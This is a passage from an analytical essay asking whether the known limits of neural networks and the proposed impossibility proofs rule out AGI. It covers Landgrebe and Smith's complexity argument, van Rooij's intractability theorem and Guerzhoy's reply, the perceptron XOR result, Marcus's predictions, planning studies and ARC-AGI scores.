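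LeCun supports this with a comparison between children and robots. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and a ten-year-old can clear a table without special training, yet nobody has built a robot that learns such tasks as easily. In talks, he has also compared the amounts of data. A large language model trains on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carried roughly 2 million bytes per second:

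16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A small child has therefore received about as much data through the eyes as the model has through text. The comparison is crude, since children born blind also learn how the world works, and one moment's view is nearly the same as the next. LeCun answers that this redundancy is useful because it lets a system learn what stays the same and what follows from what.

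The other part of LeCun's argument is that continuous data, such as video, is harder to predict than text. A language model chooses from perhaps 100,000 possible tokens and can give each one a probability, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. If a ball might roll left or right, a network that minimises its average error in each pixel will predict a faint ball on both sides. LeCun therefore proposes predicting an abstract description of the next moment that omits details such as the exact movement of leaves.

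This is a serious criticism of simple pixel prediction, but video generators already use other methods that produce sharp images without listing the possible frames. In 2025, LeCun and colleagues at Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a network of the kind he favours, on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It could then control arms in two laboratories absent from its training data, and succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else. That is far less reliable than a child, but it suggests that a network can learn much of what it needs by watching video and the small remainder from recordings of actions.

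In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, give another argument for Sutton's view that agents should learn by acting. They point out that a system trained only to imitate human reasoning would inherit its errors. If it had learned from thinkers of an earlier century, it might explain physics in terms of spirits, or accept Newton's mechanics and go no further. People corrected such ideas by making predictions and running experiments, and an AI system would have to do the same.

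Silver and Sutton propose basing rewards on measurements of the world. A health assistant might learn from a user's sleep and heart rate over several months, rather than from whether the user liked its advice. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. A computer can gain this kind of experience quickly, but even an intelligent system would have to wait as long as a doctor for months of one person's health records. Even so, Silver and Sutton expect learning from experience to lead to superhuman abilities.

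### Robots at the end of 2026

Driverless cars are the most developed test of whether learned systems can act safely in the physical world. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week in American cities. Waymo calculated that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Yet on 11 November, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction. A human driver would probably have understood the closure at once. The cars also needed far more practice than LeCun's teenager.

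Robots for general housework have no comparable record. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it often made mistakes. After training in about 100 places, its model did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained in that home. This suggests that robots can generalise to new places, but picking up dishes is a small part of housework.

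How much the state of robotics counts against AGI depends on how AGI is defined. The ten-ability test includes vision and hearing but does not require a body. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work, which could include much manual labour. If AGI means matching an adult at cognitive tasks, poor robots are at most indirect evidence of a missing ability, since a paralysed engineer can be as intelligent as any other.

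### The time that experiments take

Even a system with perfect judgement may have to wait for new evidence. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, illustrates this delay with the example of Archimedes in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026). However clever he was, Archimedes could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and measurements of the next two thousand years. Similarly, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but could not confirm that it existed until 2012.

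Luuk simulates agents that search for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. With probability β, an agent picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. If r is the share of hypotheses that would work, the chance that a test succeeds is:

β + (1 − β)r

β stands for intelligence. The table compares an ordinary agent (β = 0.1) with a superintelligent one (β = 0.9).

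| Share of hypotheses that work | Ordinary agent's success per test | Superintelligent agent's success per test | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 95% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 19% | 91% | 4.8 |
| 1% | 10.9% | 90.1% | 8.3 |

Intelligence helps most when good ideas are rare, but the speed-up can never exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9. In Luuk's simulations it ranged from 1.8 to 8.9. The maximum depends entirely on the values of β, and would be 1,000 in a comparison with an agent whose β is 0.0009.

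Intelligence does not shorten the tests. In a digital setting, where each test takes one unit of time, a perfect agent (β = 1) needed 9.4 units to make every available improvement. In a physical setting, where each test takes 100 units, it needed 902. Both figures amount to about nine tests, so the difference comes mostly from the assumed test length. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration, not as a model of real AI systems. It omits several things that might speed up discovery, such as gaining knowledge through reasoning without a test and combining earlier results in new ways. Laboratories can also save time by running many experiments at once when they do not depend on each other's results.

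Luuk argues against the idea that a superintelligent system could transform the physical world within days. The argument limits how fast progress can be but gives no reason to think that progress stops, since the perfect agent did make every improvement in the physical setting. AGI does not require new experiments, since most educated adults rely on other people's. Superintelligence may well require them, but it could outperform people despite the delay, because people must wait for the same results. If one unit of time were a day, the perfect agent would finish its physical experiments in about two and a half years, while the ordinary agent would need more than twenty.

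## Do general impossibility arguments fill the gap?

The limits of particular systems cannot show that AGI will never exist. A general argument could, if it showed that no possible machine could achieve AGI, or that no possible way of training a machine could produce it. Landgrebe and Smith base such an argument on the mathematics of complex systems. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues base theirs on the theory of how long computations take.

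### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

An early version concerned conversation. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, reasoned that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in a dialogue, that a program can only carry out such models, and that AGI would have to converse as people do. Their 2022 book extended the argument to intelligence in general. Saba (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a review that shares the book's title, called it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, which appeared in October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith restate it roughly as follows:

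1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Nobody can construct a mathematical model that captures the whole behaviour of such a system.
3. Computers can do nothing except carry out mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

A complex system, in the technical sense used here, takes in energy and never settles down, its parts affect one another differently in different contexts, and the range of states it can be in keeps changing. A mechanical clock is only complicated, and explicit equations describe what it does. Landgrebe and Smith claim that the necessary models are unobtainable, not that the mind is non-physical or that computers are too slow. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare the best possible computer emulation of a mind to a weather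 forecast, which captures only part of the weather.

### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

Formally, the argument rests on a property called non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling dice is ergodic, since one die rolled 6,000 times and 6,000 dice rolled once each both average about 3.5.

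Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many players and the typical experience of one player are then:

average growth factor = (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05

typical growth factor = √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

The players' average wealth grows 5% per round, while the typical player loses about 5%. If each player starts with $100, the gap soon becomes very large.

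| Rounds played | Average over all players | Median player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

A few very lucky players account for the high average. After 100 rounds, only about 14% of players have more than they started with, and anyone who used the average to predict their own fortune would probably be badly wrong.

Landgrebe and Smith see a similar danger in machine learning. Training reduces a model's error on past data, but a low error there guarantees good results on later data only if both come from the same distribution. They argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic and keep producing situations outside the old distribution, so the guarantee never applies.

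But the gamble is easy to model. Two multipliers and a fair coin describe it completely, and a short program can reproduce both the rising average and the typical player's decline. The logarithm of a player's money falls by an average of about 0.053 per round, whether one follows a single player or many. Non-ergodicity alone therefore does not prevent modelling. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is simpler than real complex systems, which they think lack such regular patterns. Their conclusion depends on that lack of regularity, and the gamble provides no evidence for it. A model also does not have to fail just because it lacks a guarantee.

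### People live in the same changing world

Human learners also have only the past to learn from. Simon (2023) turns this into a dilemma in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. Landgrebe and Smith hold that people cope with complex systems such as the weather and the stock market, and that a machine could do so only with an adequate model of them. Simon replies that people cope with hurricanes largely by using imperfect computer models. If those models are good enough for coping, a machine does not need better ones. If they aren't, people do not cope either, and AGI does not have to.

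In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. People often handle a surprise sensibly the first time they meet it, but evolution and years of childhood have done a great deal to prepare an adult brain. The reply also weakens their argument, because if brains can handle a changing world without an adequate mathematical model of it, intelligence does not require such a model. Landgrebe and Smith would then have to explain why a machine needs one.

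People may well adapt much better than machines when conditions change, and the earlier evidence on learning after deployment gives sceptics some support on this point. But this is a claim about how well particular systems adapt, which engineers can test and perhaps improve.

### Modelling a brain and building something equally able

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that if the brain is a complex system, nobody can model it well enough to emulate it. Simon replies that this would rule out a copy of one particular brain but not another system of the same general kind. Nobody can predict months ahead where a particular hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can simulate storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, AGI requires human-level intelligence, not a copy of a particular person's brain.

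Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a related distinction between emulating a process and matching its results. Two programs can alphabetize the same list of names by entirely different methods. Rapaport, who has worked on AI for decades, thinks most researchers in the field want to match what human cognition achieves, by whatever method works. He also objects to the standard of perfection in Landgrebe and Smith's book, which would require self-driving cars to have "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof". Neither human drivers nor Waymo's cars come with such a proof, and Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, although their trouble at a closed freeway is the kind of failure Landgrebe and Smith would expect.

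Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion therefore depends on the premise that a machine can equal human intelligence only if it contains an adequate model of the system that produces that intelligence. This premise applies to every computer, not deep learning in particular. They count trained networks as models too, "huge implicit models" that nobody wrote by hand, so they don't overlook machine learning. But they do not show that an implicit model has to capture the whole brain before it can do a person's work, and evolution produced brains without first modelling one.

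They could instead make a weaker claim, that a machine must itself be complex in their sense. Simon doubts that this would exclude computers. Simple rules on a grid, as in Conway's Game of Life, can generate very complex behaviour. Training a neural network is itself non-ergodic, because gradient descent can reach different solutions depending on where it starts.

Rapaport's other objection is that Landgrebe and Smith have not justified the word "impossible". They review the known kinds of mathematical model and find that none fits complex systems, but to conclude that none ever will, they would also have to rule out every kind that somebody might invent. Stefan Thurner and colleagues, whom Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems, reject the idea that such systems are beyond understanding and describe them as "algorithmic".

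### Two defences of AGI that prove too little

Landgrebe and Smith are on firmer ground when they criticise arguments that AGI must be possible. One of these relies on the universal approximation theorems of the late 1980s. A version of the theorem covers any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For any permitted error ε, however small, there is a network g with a single hidden layer such that

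|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every input x in the set

If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, the universal approximation theorem seems to imply that some network can produce it. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith correctly point out that the theorem does not show that training will find the right weights, that it covers only a bounded set of inputs, and that it assumes a fixed function to approximate. The theorem counters the claim that neural networks cannot *represent* some ability, but leaves open whether they can learn it.

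The other defence appeals to physics. David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so a computer could in principle simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings. Nobody could measure all that, so this is an unlikely way to build AGI.

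But the defence was meant only to show that no law of nature prevents AGI, and Landgrebe and Smith largely accept this. Their abstract calls AGI "mathematically impossible", yet they later say that their thesis is compatible with simulation in principle and concerns the "in-practice unobtainability" of models. That is a weaker kind of impossibility, which better methods might remove.

They also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain could not predict an open environment, but the person whose brain it is can't do so either. If the simulation responded to the world as that person does, it would be as intelligent as the person, despite its poor forecasts.

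### Contaminated benchmarks

Defenders of AGI also cite rising test scores. Landgrebe and Smith reply that many of the tests are unreliable, partly because models' training data contains test questions or answers, a problem called contamination. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which leading models scored close to 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after examining 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

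Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct work lower it. OpenAI chose problems that a model had struggled with, so 59.4% is probably not the rate for the whole benchmark.

A successor, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. When it appeared, leading models scored about 23% on it, while similar models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the difference.

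Other tests have similar problems. In one experiment that Landgrebe and Smith cite, researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could fill it in. This is hard to explain unless the models had already seen the questions. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects every kind of contamination. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good, luck alone will make the highest score about 1.5 standard errors too high on average.

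Landgrebe and Smith conclude that bad tests weaken the evidence that models have general abilities, but that "it would of course be a mistake" to treat such tests as support for the claim that AGI is impossible.

Previously unsolved problems avoid the most serious form of contamination, because they have no known answer that could leak into the training data. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are therefore evidence of ability in a way that a high score on a public exam may not be. They also count against a prediction in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, that tests with new material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training data. Landgrebe and Smith dated the essay three days after OpenAI released its solutions to hundreds of open problems, and six weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

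However, the proofs test only part of their thesis, because the rules of arithmetic stay fixed while a mathematician works, whereas customers, laws and competitors change. A better test would compare people and AI agents in the same job over several months, with conditions also changing in ways nobody had planned.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a theorem instead of an argument from complexity. They accept, for the sake of argument, that human thought is a form of computation, and ask how hard it would be to learn it from examples.

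They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with ideal working conditions. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, each pairing a situation s with something a person might do in it. The samples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. She must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that meets this standard:

probability that A(s) is human-like ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

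Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in every situation, n is 100 and ε(n) is 1/n². Guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 1.01% of the time. Her method also doesn't have to find such a program every time.

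Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no efficient method can do this by linking it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, a computer receives samples that pair a string of bits x with a single bit y. Either a short, fast program can always predict y from x, or no program of that length can do noticeably better than a coin toss, and the computer must determine which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so it almost certainly has no fast general solution.

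The proof then runs:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method that always meets her standard.
2. Give it samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples, and repeat the process enough times to make bad luck very unlikely.
4. If any program clearly beats chance, a good predictor exists. If none does, there is no good predictor.
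5. The method has now solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So no such method exists.

An intractable problem can have a solution, but the time or data that any general method needs to find it grows faster than every fixed power of n. When n is 100, a computer running a billion steps per second would finish a method that takes n² steps in a hundred-thousandth of a second, but would need about 40 trillion years for one that takes 2ⁿ steps. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, and that present systems are at best decoys.

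### Whose behaviour does the theorem cover?

The proof has a gap between steps 1 and 2. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D changes meaning. It is the distribution of human behaviour in the story about Dr. Ingenia, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones unlike anything a person has ever done. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on the artificial samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case step 2 would produce no contradiction.

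The theorem establishes that every efficient learning method fails on *some* distribution. The conclusion about AGI requires that they all fail on the distribution of human behaviour in particular, which van Rooij and colleagues do not prove.

Guerzhoy shows how much difference this makes by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection for testing image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the same reasoning would prove that no computer can efficiently learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

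In computer science, a problem that is hard in general often has easy cases. Suppose a host must decide whom to invite, subject to conditions such as "Anna or Ben must come, or Carla must stay away". No known method is fast for every list of such three-part conditions, but a fast method always works when each condition has at most two parts, because ruling out one part forces the other. A proof that the general problem is hard therefore does not show that a particular host's list is hard. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further and argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or people, since its results mostly concern fully general solutions.

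That is too dismissive, because hardness results do give engineers a reason not to look for a method that always works. But partial methods can be extremely useful. According to *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits we would get if P equalled NP, that is, if computers could quickly find every answer they can quickly check.

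Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems fail to meet even Dr. Ingenia's low standard. This is hard to reconcile with how well language models predict text. If the situation is a passage of human writing and the behaviour is its next word, a random guess among 100,000 candidates is right once in 100,000 tries, and language models are right far more often than that. The researchers could answer that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become increasingly complex, but then it would not show whether learning requires too much computation for situations as complex as those people actually face.

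The standard also measures likeness to people, while most definitions of AGI concern what a system can achieve. A program that designed better bridges than any engineer, using methods no engineer would think of, might score badly. The theorem applies to any method of learning from samples of human behaviour, not only deep learning, but it does not cover systems that learn from proof checkers, experiments or other results.

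### Attempts to repair the proof

Someone might try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. For example, people can encrypt a message with pen and paper using a secret key, and nobody could learn to predict the encrypted text without the key. Guerzhoy answers that this failure is not interesting, since another person could not predict the text either. If the training data included the key and the intermediate steps, the task might become easy. A successful repair would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and a proof that this behaviour is hard to learn in a way that matters.

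Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that AGI is learnable, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original theorem. In another 2026 paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy sorted well-known objections to language models by the kind of limit they assert. A surprising number are claims about learnability. One is LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could represent such a model, so the dispute is over whether it can learn one from text.

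Guerzhoy also argues from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced people who use language. If no physical process could do this efficiently, either P equals NP or something astronomically unlikely happened here. This is a good reply to the claim that human-level intelligence is intractable for every physical process. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour. Evolution also had a whole planet and billions of years, so its success does not show that a company could repeat it in a decade.

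### The no-free-lunch theorem

Another general result, the no-free-lunch theorem, doesn't rule out AGI, though it is sometimes taken to show that no learning method can be truly general. Suppose that a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of eight inputs, and a learner has seen the answers for seven. Two rules fit those answers, one giving 0 for the last input and the other giving 1. If all rules are equally likely, every learner will be right half the time. The theorem extends this to learning in general and applies to people as much as to neural networks. It would count against AGI only if the problems AGI must solve were spread evenly over all possible rules, and they clearly are not. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, for example, and the laws of physics will be the same tomorrow as they are today. A learner whose built-in assumptions, or inductive bias, match such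 patterns can do far better than chance, as Guerzhoy notes of the networks designed for images. Nobody has proved whether engineers can find assumptions good enough for AGI, although human brains evidently have some that are good enough for human intelligence.

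## How have earlier claims about what neural networks cannot do turned out?

Nobody has proved that AGI is impossible, so sceptics often support the persistence premise by induction. They argue that if no fix has removed a limit so far, the next one probably will not either. For example, researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989 and still have no complete solution. The strength of this argument depends partly on how similar claims have turned out. People have made claims about what neural networks cannot do since the 1960s, and some were specific enough to check.

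### Perceptrons and XOR

In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of simple trainable networks that Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the late 1950s. In the simplest version, an output unit switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. This version cannot compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

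The proof uses weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t. The output must stay off for the inputs (0,0), so t cannot be negative. It must switch on for (1,0) and (0,1), so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. Because t is not negative, w₁ + w₂ is then also greater than t, so the output switches on for (1,1), where XOR requires it to stay off.

Adding a single hidden unit between the inputs and the output removes the limit. In the network below, every connection has a weight of 1 except the one from the hidden unit to the output, which has a weight of −2.

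| Inputs | Hidden unit (on above 1.5) | Sum reaching the output | Output (on above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Network researchers already knew that extra layers would help, but they had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert's view that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile" was an "intuitive judgment", not a theorem. Researchers eventually solved the training problem by replacing the on/off threshold with a smooth curve, which lets gradient descent calculate how the error depends on every weight, including those of hidden units. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised this method, backpropagation, in 1986. In one experiment from that period, a network learned XOR in 2,232 training cycles.

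People read Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were a dead end, and it contributed to a long decline in research on them. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) conceded that he and Minsky had "really demonstrated something much less than this". He recalled that it sometimes took them years to prove or refute a single hunch about perceptrons, although they knew these machines extremely well. He still called attempts to put neural networks to practical use misleading, but banks began using them to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s.

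The theorem that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute XOR still holds. The mistake was to assume, on a hunch, that neural networks in general shared this limit.

### Marcus's lists

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Gary Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning and concluded that AGI would also require other techniques. In *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Świechowski gave five overlapping reasons why AGI was "still far beyond reach of deep learning". Some of their main claims have held up better than others.

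| Claimed limit | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Needs huge amounts of data | Still true of pretraining, but a pretrained model can pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its input |
| Transfers little from one task to another | Largely overturned, since one model now handles a very wide range of tasks |
| Cannot reason beyond its examples | Overturned in mathematics, less clear elsewhere |
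| Cannot be understood from outside | Still largely true, since the explanations that models write do not always match how they reached an answer |
| Gives answers that nobody can fully trust | Still true, though errors are less common |

Some of the examples are now out of date. Świechowski imagined a photograph of a moon crater in which the shadows could make a hollow look like a hill. A person might use a time stamp on the picture to work out where the sun was, but Świechowski thought one model was unlikely to learn both to classify the image and to read the text on it. Current models routinely read text in images.

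Marcus's best-known article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. The title was wrong about the next few years, but the argument was narrower. Marcus wrote that getting better at predicting words is not the same as comprehension, and that the observed relationship between scale and performance "might not hold forever". In May 2022, he also offered Elon Musk a bet on five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

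- watch a film and say accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters;
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description by a non-expert;
- convert any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

A list like this is unusually useful because it has a deadline and names tasks rather than qualities such as comprehension. AI has made a lot of progress on the last item. It wrote the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, though the item requires converting any proof a mathematician might choose. Judging by the robots of 2026, AI is much further from completing the kitchen task.

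Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, declared that "pure scaling" had failed. As evidence, he cited Grok 3, which was trained with 15 times as much computation as its predecessor but produced a report of a nonexistent earthquake in Montana and could not label the basic parts of a bicycle. He also doubted that letting models reason for longer would be enough. He expected this method to work less well on open-ended problems than on mathematics and programming, where developers were demonstrating it and could generate large amounts of checked data. Models have since improved enormously at mathematics, but the gap between checkable and open-ended work that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described in November 2026 is roughly what he predicted.

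### Planning and reasoning

Starting in 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University argued that language models cannot plan. Their main test was Blocksworld, in which the model must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems. When the researchers replaced words such as "block" and "stack" with unrelated ones but left the logic unchanged, GPT-4 solved almost none, so it had probably been relying on familiar wording.

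In September 2024, the same group tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of problems that needed at least 20 steps. A conventional planning program solved the standard set easily. The original claim was therefore right about models that answer at once, but the limit shrank considerably when developers changed how they trained and ran a model of the same general kind.

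The dispute resumed in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle of increasing difficulty. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain difficulty. Near that point, the models began to reason less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the correct procedure hardly helped.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. A small, constant error rate is enough to make accuracy collapse on such a task. Suppose that a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time:

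| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero |

A person who understood the puzzle perfectly would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 32,767 moves. In a widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen pointed out that the full list of moves for the largest towers would not fit within the models' output limit. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models produced one. He also noticed that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the models had been marked as failing when they didn't solve them.

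Lawsen later said that he wrote the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. It also doesn't explain some of Apple's evidence. The models were already failing at ten disks, even though the list of moves for ten disks fits within the limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than about five in the river-crossing puzzle, one version of which takes only 11 moves to solve. The length of the solutions cannot explain that difference. A likelier explanation is that the Tower of Hanoi is common on the internet and the river-crossing puzzle is much rarer, which would mean that these models reasoned better about familiar problems. The experiment was good evidence of a weakness in the models of early 2025, but it could not show that later models would share it.

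### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Models had grown much larger in that time and improved on almost every other test, so their low scores on ARC-AGI looked like good evidence of a fundamental limit.

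In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, another model trained to reason before answering, scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much computation it scored 87.5%, but this cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 to pay a person. Although OpenAI had trained o3 on public examples of the puzzles, ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough and said that nobody could have obtained it by giving GPT-4 more computation. That assessment supports Marcus's claim about pure scaling, but the result counts against the persistence premise because o3 was still a large neural network trained by gradient descent.

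Chollet and his colleagues made the second version harder, and in the third they replaced the grids with small video games. The player of an ARC-AGI-3 game receives no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. A system earns most for finishing a level in few moves:

level score = (moves by a good human player / moves by the system)²

A system that needs twice as many moves as the human scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%. Squaring the ratio exaggerates inefficiency, but the scores at the launch in March 2026 were too low to come from a system that finished most levels slowly. The best later scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

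| Version | Released | Early score | Best score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 was still scoring only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a result that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". The score was low partly because of the test's software. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the same model scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves and summarise its history when space ran out. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. Human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the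 next, so this setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people.

Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning, according to ARC Prize. GPT-6.2's score of 100% also comes from the setup that lets it keep its reasoning. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it scores 70.3% in the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. In both setups, a failure that looked fundamental in March had mostly disappeared by the autumn.

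These results still call for caution. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says it believes that developers had trained models, deliberately or not, on many puzzles like those in the first two versions of its test. In one trial, Google's Gemini 3 correctly treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which colours the numbers stood for. The third version's private games were deliberately made different from the public ones, but outsiders cannot rule out that companies also trained models on many similar games.

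Scores can be misleading when a system has been prepared for particular games. Software that researchers had designed around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but left it at 0% on a different one. More general software does better. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on a freely available model, that records the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training any weights on the test games. But Frieder built the system for these tests, so the score is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar job.

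A sceptic can also point out that Chollet's group has repeatedly found new tasks that people can do and leading models cannot. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human intelligence as "definitionally a moving target", and the group plans to release a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, in early 2027. Each new test shows that a gap remained when the test appeared, but if the gap were permanent, scores on the old tests would have stayed low.

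### Failed forecasts and lasting limits

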